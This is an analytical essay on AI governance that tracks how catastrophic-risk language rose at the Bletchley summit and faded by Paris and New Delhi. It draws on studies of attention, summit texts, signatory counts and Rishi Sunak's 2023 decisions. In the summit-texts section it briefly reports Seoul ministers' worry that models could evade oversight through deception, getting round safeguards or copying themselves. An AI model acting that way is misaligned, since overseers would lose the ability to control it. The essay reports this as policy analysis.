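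Kingdon thought the national mood influenced what officials paid attention to. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested this with about 4.9 million public tweets that used the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keywords to identify discussion of innovation, ethics and international competition, and tested whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did.

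| Subject | Congress's average tweets per week | Extra tweets when public attention rose | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The rise in public attention is one standard deviation, a measure of how much the weekly numbers typically vary. The p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none existed. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

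Congress had much less influence on the public. A comparable rise in its tweets was associated with only 2.4 per cent more tweets from the public. More coverage in the New York Times was associated with 13.1 per cent more tweets from Congress. Schiff's second model, which included all three groups and estimated effects over the following weeks, gave a similar pattern. In that model, public attention accounted for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

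Schiff concluded that the public leads politicians' attention to AI, but only when the public discusses AI in general or innovation. The evidence that the public leads is stronger than the evidence that it does so only on those topics. The estimate for ethics is uncertain rather than zero, and its difference from the estimate for innovation could easily be due to chance. The change in what each group tweeted about is a clearer sign that the public was not driving interest in ethics. Ethics went from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, while its share of public tweets rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent. Experts, campaign groups or particular events may have driven the increase in Congress.

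People who tweet with the hashtag #AI are also a small and unusual part of the public. A product launch could have prompted both groups to tweet in the same week, and Schiff warns against a causal reading. The effect was small in absolute terms, at one or two extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress.

A much larger study, *Bottom Up?*, used more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021 to examine what state legislators pay attention to across all subjects. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary by CSMaP, the research centre behind the study, reports that legislators respond to both constituents and national politicians, but that politically engaged partisans in their own state have a stronger influence. If politicians listen mainly to their own active supporters, "national mood" is too broad a term for what influences them.

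### News coverage after ChatGPT

The tweets and federal documents all predate the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which changed media coverage of AI. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles published in the six months before and after the launch by 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. They extracted 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI and used software to label the situations described in them. In a warning, for example, the software identified who gave it and what it was about. Two people then classified samples of the sentences about danger by hand.

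Coverage rose tenfold after the launch. Journalists wrote more about experts and political leaders, associated AI more closely with dangers and risks, and described different kinds of threat than before. Most of the earlier research that Ryazanov and colleagues reviewed had found that coverage was positive overall, with a slight negative trend.

The tenfold figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. They also left out newspapers behind paywalls, such as the New York Times, which ministers and their advisers may be more likely to read. They did not try to separate the effect of ChatGPT from other events in the same months.

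The study period ended on 31 May 2023, five months before the Bletchley summit, so coverage of AI's dangers had grown before the summit. This timing is consistent with the press having helped persuade governments that there was a problem. But the growing presence of political leaders in the coverage suggests that influence ran both ways, since a minister who talks about AI risk makes news. A general sense of danger also does not determine which danger a government should address, so a summit host could take the same headlines as a reason to discuss job losses, discrimination or loss of control.

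### How AI policy becomes partisan

Agreement that AI is a problem can break down once politicians discuss what to do about it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), combined a survey of state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 with four case studies of AI regulation. In the survey, 65 per cent of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73 per cent considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties hardly differed on either question. But 67 per cent of Democrats favoured formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans, and 51 per cent of Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 per cent of Republicans.

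Only 129 legislators from 44 states answered, about 2 per cent of those invited. They resembled their colleagues in sex and length of service, but Republicans were over-represented, and respondents may well have been more interested in AI. The case studies matter more because they show the same division in actual votes.

In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. The sponsor, a Republican, then focused on transparency and removed the requirement that the software be free from bias, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, a group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required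 some employers to report applicants' race.

The two Colorado cases showed the opposite pattern. A 2021 bill against discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote, with insurance associations on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. In 2022, a bill restricting facial recognition in schools and policing won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and the organisations that used the technology were divided.

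Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger party loyalties: how advocates define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part and which policy area the proposal falls into. They call the search for a favourable area "subsystem shopping". They also warn of "pseudo-consensus", in which both parties vote for a weak measure. Democrats may see it as a first step, while Republicans may hope it will prevent stricter rules.

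The same could happen between governments. They might all sign a statement on managing AI risk because it doesn't require them to say which policy tools they would accept, then disagree when the next summit host asks. This could explain why vague promises lapse even if the governments' interests haven't changed.

The Idaho case also shows that companies sometimes support regulation. The head of the bail insurers' trade association helped draft the bill because the software threatened his members' business. An industry that stands to lose from AI can be a better organised advocate for rules than the people worried about AI's risks.

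### The missing failures

All four of these bills became law. Jacobson and colleagues chose them partly because enacted bills leave fuller records, and they acknowledge that they could not observe proposals that partisanship had killed. Sponsors in other states may have made the same switch from bias to transparency and failed to pass their bills.

Research on policy entrepreneurs has the same weakness when it starts with a policy that passed, as the veterans' experiment shows. The experiment found no sign that the advocate's briefings had won the 16 bills any co-sponsors, but nine of the bills became law. A researcher who studied one of those nine afterwards would have found a passionate, well-connected advocate who had met legislators in their offices, and might reasonably have given him much of the credit.

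### From legislators to summit hosts

For a proposal to enter a summit declaration, an official has to notice it, the host has to put it into a draft, and the other governments have to accept the wording. The email experiments, which measure whether messages are opened, cover only the first step. The lobbying experiments come closer to the decision to support a proposal, and their results are less encouraging for advocates. Neither type of experiment has an equivalent of the final negotiation, because a legislator can co-sponsor a bill without anyone else's consent.

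A host government has already chosen AI as its subject, has staff working on the summit and needs proposals to fill the agenda. Getting its attention should therefore be easier than getting a busy state legislator's, so a good story may matter less and a workable plan more. Stories could still help with ministers from other countries who know little about AI. The experiments also measured the effect of only one or two messages, whereas the process Kingdon calls softening up can take years of meetings and revisions.

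Averages also matter less at a summit than in a mass email campaign. A campaign that emails 7,300 offices benefits from a slightly higher response rate, whoever responds. A campaigner for a summit commitment may need to persuade one envoy, and no average can predict how that person will react.

The advantage of having a trusted insider seems more likely to carry over to summits than the power of stories, since summit advocates also depend on officials to take up their proposals. The difference between agreeing on a problem and agreeing on a policy tool to address it should also apply, because governments differ over regulation at least as much as American parties do. Both are guesses based on evidence from one country's legislatures.

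### What a better test would need

A better study would begin before a summit, with a list of every proposal that governments, companies and campaigners had put to the host. Researchers would record how detailed each proposal was, what it would cost, who promoted it and which officials supported it. At least two people would classify the proposals without knowing their outcomes. The researchers would also need successive drafts of the summit text, with each government's comments, to see when a sentence was added or removed and who had asked for the change.

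Experiments could answer some of the narrower questions. An organisation that briefs delegations could randomly choose whether a scientist or a campaigner gives each briefing, or which delegations it briefs before the negotiations and which afterwards. It would then compare what the delegations wrote about the draft, rather than whether they opened an email.

The small number of governments is a serious obstacle to experiments. If researchers briefed 14 of 28 delegations and a fifth of the others supported a proposal, about 70 per cent of the briefed delegations would have to support it for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Delegations also talk to each other, so those without a briefing might hear the arguments second-hand, which would make the briefing look less effective than it was. Researchers could combine several summits or include other international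 negotiations, but this would mix different hosts and subjects.

Preparation, which is central to Kingdon's theory, is even harder to test by experiment, because researchers cannot randomly choose which proposals receive years of specialist work. Comparing proposals at the same summit is still the better option, but researchers would have to measure the supporters' connections beforehand, because people with good access to a government may also have more money and time to prepare.

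## What the summit texts kept, weakened and dropped

Governments adopted five main texts at the four summits, because leaders and ministers issued separate ones in Seoul. All five are on official websites, so anyone can trace a proposal from one summit to the next. By New Delhi, the language on catastrophic harm, loss of control and risk thresholds had gone. But the shift was less clear-cut than the summits' changing names suggest. The first declaration already contained much of what later hosts emphasised, and it left out the two best-known results of its own summit, the scientific report and the British safety institute.

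### The wider agenda in the Bletchley Declaration

The Bletchley Declaration begins with AI's "enormous global opportunities". Its first two paragraphs, about 210 of some 1,100 words in the UK Government's official copy, describe what AI could do for health, education, science, clean energy and the United Nations' development goals. Risks first appear in the third paragraph, where the governments listed human rights, fairness, bias and privacy among the matters needing attention. The declaration first mentions frontier AI in the fourth paragraph.

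In the fourth paragraph, the one people quote, the governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also warned of loss of control, which they called "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

In the next paragraph, the governments left themselves plenty of freedom. They wrote that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to governance and could classify risks according to national circumstances. Further on, they welcomed policies that would help developing countries build AI capacity and "address the development gap". A later host who wanted a summit about growth or access to AI could quote Bletchley in support.

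The governments also resolved to cooperate more closely on frontier AI, through existing forums and "future international AI Safety Summits", and to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. They looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and they did, but none of the later summits had "Safety" in its name.

### Eight items across four summits

The table below follows eight items through the texts. The Seoul column combines the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which the leaders signed, with the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The Paris column uses the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the version EU governments received three days before the summit.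 The adopted statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada also published, closely matches it. The New Delhi text comes from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

| Item | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | Introduced: "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Weakened: "severe risks" | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of control | Introduced: "unintended issues of control" | Strengthened: "evade human oversight" | Absent | Absent |
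| Shared risk thresholds | Absent | Introduced: "identify thresholds" | Absent, though governments "note" the voluntary commitments from earlier summits | Absent |
| Testing before deployment | Testing only in general: "systems for safety testing" | Testing strengthened, timing still absent: "credible external evaluations" | Absent | Absent |
| Scientific report | Absent, but a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" | Introduced: "future evidence-based reports on AI risk" | Absent | Absent |
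| Cooperation among safety institutes | Absent | Introduced: "nurturing networks between these organizations" | Absent | Absent |
| Development and the digital divide | Introduced: "address the development gap" | Strengthened: "bridge AI and digital divides" | Strengthened: "narrow the inequalities" | Central, but its main charter merely noted |
| Energy and environment | Introduced as a benefit of AI: "clean energy, biodiversity, and climate" | Strengthened: "energy and resource consumption" | Strengthened: "observatory on the energy impact of AI" | Kept: "energy efficient AI systems" |

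Loss of control got its most detailed treatment in Seoul, where ministers wrote that a model might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without human permission. They also wanted more data on models with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", meaning the ability to carry out long tasks on their own.

The leaders' declaration from the day before contains none of this. It refers to a "broad range of risks" and deals mostly with cooperation. The 27 countries agreed on stronger language than the small group of allies behind the declaration, even though a smaller group should have found it easier to agree. Perhaps the hosts always meant the ministers to handle the detail.

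The ministers also introduced risk thresholds. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the point at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, made a firmer claim, that countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds". The ministers never called the thresholds "shared" or promised to apply any. They had agreed on a task and a target date but had not yet defined a threshold. Kingdon's theory predicts that such a promise will lapse, and the Paris text does not include it.

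Cooperation among the safety institutes also disappeared from the Paris text, even though it was much further along. The leaders in Seoul had attached an annex about it, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), and the ministers planned to share evaluation datasets and develop testing guidelines together.

In the five texts, governments never asked anyone to test a model before releasing it. The UK Government set out the plan for such tests in a separate chair's statement from Bletchley. In the Bletchley declaration, governments said developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but did not specify when to test.

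The Paris text kept a paragraph on safety. In it, the governments wrote that benefiting from AI "depends on advancing Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. Their only promises in that paragraph were to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, complained that the French government had signed Bletchley's warning about misuse and control and then failed to address it. *The Paris AI Summit*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, welcomed the same change as a move away from talk of existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability, inclusivity and the future of work. This overstates the contrast, because the word "existential" does not appear in the Bletchley Declaration and human rights are in each of its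 first three paragraphs. The future of work was more of an addition, since Bletchley had mentioned employment only in passing.

The New Delhi declaration omits the words "safety", "risk" and "frontier", as well as "human rights", "bias" and "privacy". Instead, the governments recognised "the importance of security in AI systems", along with "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) lists bias, surveillance and job losses among the known harms for which the declaration offers no concrete mechanism. The declaration was therefore also a setback for people who had criticised Bletchley for neglecting everyday harms.

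Development and energy, both in the first declaration, fared best in the later texts, though the meaning of the energy item changed. At Bletchley, clean energy was something AI might help to provide. In Seoul, ministers asked developers to consider how much energy AI itself consumes, and encouraged low-power chips and environmentally friendly data centres. Nine months later, the Paris participants wrote that they had discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time". The subject was already in the Seoul text, although the claim may be true of the format used in Paris.

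### What "noting" means

In diplomatic texts, to "endorse" or "support" something expresses more agreement than to "note" it. The governments at the Paris summit noted the safety commitments, which a commentary republished by eTrade for all describes as a very weak form of recognition, just short of ignoring them.

But the leaders in Seoul had used the same verb. They "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments", the companies' new promises, in a declaration that was otherwise friendly to safety work. The ministers there also noted the interim scientific report, although they went on to support future editions. The verb alone is therefore poor evidence that governments had changed their minds by Paris. The fact that they added so little to it there is better evidence.

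The New Delhi declaration is a stronger reason not to read too much into one verb. In it, governments "take note" six times of the summit's own initiatives, such as a charter on spreading access to AI, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. The Indian government was surely not trying to play down its own charter. "Take note" may have been the most that about 90 countries would agree to.

The English title of the Paris text is "statement" rather than "declaration", which the same commentary interprets as a deliberate reduction in ambition. But the French version is titled *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (Élysée, 2025), and the ministers in Seoul had also called their text a statement.

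### Counting the words

Journalists and researchers sometimes use word counts to show how the summits changed. Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* counts 799 words in the Paris statement. That is about right, since the version sent to EU governments has about 790, but readers can learn little about the statement's contents from its length.

According to the commentary on eTrade for all, "safety" and "risk" dominated the first two summits' texts, while the Paris text emphasised "innovation", "governance" and the "public good". The counts below cover the body of each text, without titles and headings, and use the circulated version for Paris. "Risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based", and "innovation" includes "pro-innovation".

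| Text | "Safety" | "Risk" | "Frontier" | "Innovation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 12 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 20 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| Paris Statement | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| New Delhi Declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The commentary is right about "risk", which almost vanished in Paris, and about "governance", which appeared five times there. But "safety" still appeared more often than "innovation", and "innovation" was no more frequent in Paris or New Delhi than in the Seoul leaders' declaration. "Public good" hardly appeared in Paris, although "public interest" did.

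The counts have weaknesses. One of the 20 uses of "safety" in the ministers' statement is in "social safety nets", and one of the four in the Paris text is in the name of the Bletchley summit. The texts also differ in length, and the counts don't measure how firm a promise is, which matters more than how often a word appears.

Coding whole sentences would be a better method. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) did this for 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. Pérez-Urbina labelled each sentence by its attitude to technology, then compared the share of each text that expressed excessive trust in technology with the share that opposed such trust. Five of the seven executives became more trusting over time. In 13 of the 14 texts, the writer acknowledged a risk and then justified it, played it down or offered a way of managing it that favoured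 technology. A simple count would miss this pattern because it would record the acknowledgement only as a mention of risk.

Pérez-Urbina used the summit texts only as background and did not code them. He suggested that the Seoul summit foreshadowed the later change by explicitly adding innovation to the agenda. Seoul made innovation one of three priorities, but the governments at Bletchley had already asked for a pro-innovation approach.

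The language also changed outside the AI summits. Lawfare found that G7 leaders wrote much less about global risks in their 2025 statement on AI and prosperity than they had before. They mentioned pressure on power grids and the danger of missing out on the technology, but not deepfake fraud or AI-powered biological threats. Because the G7 had a different host that year, the preferences of the French and Indian hosts are less likely to explain the whole change.

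### Who signed

Press reports give several different totals for Paris and New Delhi, partly because some count only countries and others include international organisations.

| Text | Countries | Organisations | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28, then 29 | EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 | EU | Yes | Yes | No |
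| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 | EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris Statement | 58 | EU, African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration | 90 | EU, IFAD | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries signed the Paris summit text. Adding the EU and the African Union Commission makes 60, the figure in the Deccan Herald. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64, which may include some that joined late.

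The rise in endorsements of the New Delhi declaration is easier to reconstruct. India's state broadcaster reported 88 countries and organisations on 21 February in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 names, including Bangladesh. On 24 February, The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) listed Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala as new supporters. The foreign ministry's list also includes Colombia, which brings the total to 92. Two of the 92 are the EU and IFAD, the UN's agricultural development fund, so the "91 nations" in the headline were 89 countries and two organisations.

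CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* calls the Paris statement the most inclusive up to that point, comparing its support with 29 signatories at Bletchley and 11 in Seoul. The ranking is correct, but the Seoul figure counts only the leaders' statement. The ministers' statement from Seoul had almost as many signatories as the Bletchley declaration.

China's absence from the ministers' statement at Seoul is better evidence of its reluctance than its absence from the Seoul Declaration. According to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), China was present at the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement. The leaders' group that issued the Declaration did not include China, although *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an account of British AI policy, describes China as having refrained from signing it.

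The Bletchley countries missing from the Paris list included the United States, the United Kingdom and, according to Wildeford, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that several countries from the Bletchley process refused to sign, though a missing name can also mean that a government had not decided in time. A year later, all of the original 28 countries except Nigeria and Turkey endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

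The New Delhi declaration attracted the most signatures and contains the least about risk. The Indian government delayed its release by a day to collect more signatures, according to the Oman Observer. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, but the United States still endorsed the declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept cooperation if it is voluntary and non-binding. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how much governments agreed to do.

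### Drafts and missing reasons

Papers from the Council of the European Union show that governments settled most of the wording before the later summits began. *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all the member states had voted for the EU to endorse the Paris statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that the Council circulated six days before the New Delhi summit, differs from the adopted declaration only in small corrections and the list of signatories.

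By the time delegates arrived in New Delhi, it was therefore too late to improve the wording on safety, and a government's main remaining choice was whether to sign. In Kingdon's terms, the window for changing a text closes before the summit's public sessions begin, so speeches in those sessions are unlikely to explain what the text contains.

A series of drafts can show when negotiators added or removed a phrase, but not why, unless it also records the governments' comments. The New Delhi draft was already a revision, and an earlier version might show whether the text had ever included "safety". If the word was deleted, one government might have objected, the host might have wanted a shorter text, or negotiators might have traded it for something else.

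The Paris statement does not mention the International AI Safety Report, and here too the text alone does not show why. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* found it telling that governments had made no substantial safety commitments despite the report's publication. The French government may have disliked the report's message, or the negotiators may have seen no need to mention completed work.

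The texts also don't record what anyone did afterwards. The British government commissioned the scientific report at Bletchley, and its first full edition came out days before the Paris summit, but someone who read only the government texts would conclude that the report began in Seoul and ended before Paris.

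## How frontier AI risk reached the Bletchley agenda

In March 2023, the British government thought it was too early to act specifically on the large models behind chatbots. Seven months later, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, mentioned human extinction in a speech, and the following week he hosted a summit on the risks of those models. He had been in office throughout, so a change of government can't explain the change of policy.

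Political scientists investigate a shift like this by process tracing, reconstructing a decision step by step from documents and witnesses to test rival explanations. The method suits Bletchley fairly well because government papers give dates for most of the steps. The private meetings are harder to reconstruct because most people who have described them took part or relied on someone who did.

### The warnings of spring 2023

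OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Sunak became prime minister, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. In the government's first considered response, a policy paper that March, ministers accepted that such models might affect their plans but wrote that specific regulation would be "premature" and could stifle innovation, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts. The government also announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute, but it began largely as an industrial project, intended to give the country AI capabilities of its own and to encourage the use of safe and reliable models.

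ChatGPT's popularity had not put catastrophic risk on the government's agenda, but over the next two months well-known people in the field argued publicly that it belonged there. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model. The signatories included Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Ian Hogarth, a British technology entrepreneur. A Conservative MP, Damian Collins, cited the letter in the House of Commons and argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe.

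On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google to speak freely, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The government cited this warning eight days later when it announced the summit. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers then as "in a state of panic". In the American documents Schiff studied, officials had rarely mentioned earlier warnings from famous people. The 2023 warnings may have had more effect because millions of people had used a chatbot by then, or because the companies' own leaders had joined in. But the extinction warning can't have started the process, because Sunak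 had discussed the subject with three of those leaders the week before.

### The Downing Street meeting

Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on 24 May. According to their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed voluntary safety measures and risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Sunak said the UK was well placed to lead the international discussion. The statement does not mention a summit or early access to models.

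Two people with knowledge of the meeting gave a more dramatic account in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). After a polite conversation about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit in November and persuaded each to let British officials test new models before release.

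The declaration became public six days after the meeting. Sunak may have known about it in advance, or the witnesses may have merged two events in memory. The promise of access may also have come later, since Sunak only announced it on 12 June.

The accounts also differ on who raised the idea of a summit. TIME reports that Sunak invited the companies, while *From Turing to Tomorrow*, relying on a press report from 2024, says the executives argued that Britain could lead one. The public record doesn't settle the question, which matters to anyone who suspects the companies of setting the agenda. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had already proposed a global summit on the ethical use of AI, to be held in London by the end of 2019.

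The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the British institute to the Downing Street meeting. This slightly oversimplifies the institute's origins, because the joint statement already refers to the taskforce and its £100 million. The meeting more plausibly helped secure the companies' cooperation and shift the taskforce's focus towards safety.

### From announcement to agenda

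Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, the day he met President Biden in Washington. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, said that countries, companies and researchers would agree measures "to evaluate and monitor" the most significant risks, so testing was part of the plan from the beginning. It also advertised Britain's AI industry, the country's freedom to act quickly outside the EU and the arrival of a new European headquarters for Palantir, an American technology company. Hassabis and Amodei welcomed the summit in the same document.

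Later in June, Sunak appointed Hogarth to chair the taskforce, and its work shifted towards safety. In its first progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, the taskforce explained that it was changing its name because of the potentially significant risks of frontier systems. It also introduced an advisory board of AI researchers and national security figures.

The government announced the date and venue in August and the five objectives in September. By October, Sunak was working on the wording of the declaration. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported on 19 October that he was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The declaration used a slightly longer version of the phrase two weeks later. This is unusually direct evidence that a host put its own view of the problem into a summit text.

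The discussion paper on frontier risks came out on 25 October. It identified the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust that would deny people the benefits of AI, although critics had expected doom. Sunak gave his main speech the next day. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, suggested the nickname "Dr Doom" for him because he had talked about humanity losing control of a superintelligence. But Sunak also told his audience there was no cause for alarm yet, promised £2.5 billion for computing power, and said Britain would not "rush to regulate".

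### The people behind it

Matt Clifford is the clearest example of a policy entrepreneur inside the government. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in people starting technology businesses, and chaired ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. According to a profile in TIME, he helped design the taskforce in the spring of 2023 and led the negotiations at the summit. In an article published just before it, he wrote that governments had to build public expertise in AI safety and that he hoped the summit would speed this up. He was therefore promoting a specific proposal while running the meeting that would consider it.

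Hogarth came from outside and held stronger views. In a newspaper article that Hillebrandt quoted in an online forum, he supported "significant regulation by governments" and a plan to turn the leading companies into something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. He then spent the months before Bletchley building a government research team. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* quotes him calling the taskforce the most significant effort on AI safety by any state.

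Nitarshan Rajkumar, a less famous adviser, may have mattered as much. He was a former AI researcher who advised the technology secretary, and his Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative biography, *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, credits him with co-creating the summit and co-founding the institute. When Rajkumar left the civil service, Hogarth said he had done "an extraordinary amount" to make the institute happen (UKTN, 2024), and Clifford praised him too. Biographies and farewell messages tend to be generous, but Clifford and Hogarth had worked on the same projects and were in a position to judge his contribution.

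Outside the government, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety organised the two public warnings. Researchers including Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, argued in 2023 for regulating only the few most powerful models. Anderljung also co-wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow*, so that history is partly a participant's account. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, recommended that the taskforce report directly to the prime minister. These documents show what each group proposed, but not whether the government acted because of it.

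Critics alleged that a network of funders had captured the policy. Two days before the summit, Byline Times published *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation by the journalistic non-profit The Citizens. It reported that Hassabis and another DeepMind founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had invested in Clifford's company. It also reported that David Krueger, a researcher on the taskforce, had received about $2.3 million from bodies linked to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them worry about catastrophic AI. One technical partner of the summit, the Alignment Research Center, took advice from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with the movement.

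The Citizens concluded from these ties that the taskforce "risks being unduly influenced", but did not identify a decision that the money had changed. The technology department did not answer their questions, though the taskforce had said that its appointments would follow the normal rules on conflicts of interest. McBride (2023) wrote in *Why the UK AI Safety Summit will fail to be meaningful* that the movement's views had found strong support among Sunak and his advisers, but did not name an adviser or a meeting. Funders could still have had a slower influence by paying for research on catastrophic risk for years before any minister asked about it. Kingdon would call this softening up, and it would not require anyone to have broken a rule.

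### Six proposals and what became of them

Advocates offered governments several ways to deal with frontier AI in 2023. The most demanding ones did worst.

| Proposal | Some of its supporters | Result at Bletchley |
|---|---|---|
| A pause in training larger models | Future of Life Institute, the campaign group Pause AI | Absent from the agreed texts |
| Licensing, or proof of safety before release | Some summit participants, Damian Collins | Left for later summits |
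| An international agency or joint laboratory | Hogarth, for the laboratory, before his appointment | Absent from the agreed texts |
| A scientific body like the UN's climate panel | Sunak | One report, with an international advisory panel |
| Government testing of models | Sunak, Clifford, the taskforce | A British institute and a voluntary plan |
| Company safety policies | The British government, leading developers | Seven companies published policies |

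Campaigners from Pause AI stood outside the gates at Bletchley with placards. Inside, Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, told reporters that he saw no evidence of catastrophic harm from models the size of GPT-4. However, he thought governments and companies would have to seriously consider a pause within about five years. *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) reports his comments, and also reports that many people in the industry had dismissed the March letter as unenforceable.

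Licensing got a little further, because requiring proof of safety before release was among the eight ideas left for later summits. In its summary, the UK Government noted that this requirement could cover existing models or begin at a certain level of capability. The list did not include Hogarth's joint laboratory or the idea of an agency with inspectors like those who monitor nuclear material.

Sunak proposed the scientific body in his October speech, modelling it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose member governments approve its summaries line by line. The countries at Bletchley instead supported Bengio's report, which independent academics would write. This was much less than a permanent international body, but it was quicker to set up and gave governments less opportunity to weaken the findings.

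Participants urged all frontier developers to publish safety policies and improve them, but set no minimum standard.

Participants also disagreed about open models, which developers release for anyone to download and modify. Supporters value the transparency, while opponents point out that nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told TIME that the summit had not allowed enough time to reach agreement.

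### How testing became voluntary access

Government testing is the best-documented example of a proposal that narrowed as it was put into practice. When Sunak announced in June that three companies would provide "early or priority access" to their models, his staff had agreed the wording with the companies but not the technical details. According to TIME, a small team in Downing Street was still working out what the promise meant.

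The government then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run a copy. The companies refused. They had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft, and feared that other governments, including undemocratic ones, would ask for them too. British officials found that they could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface. They dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake.

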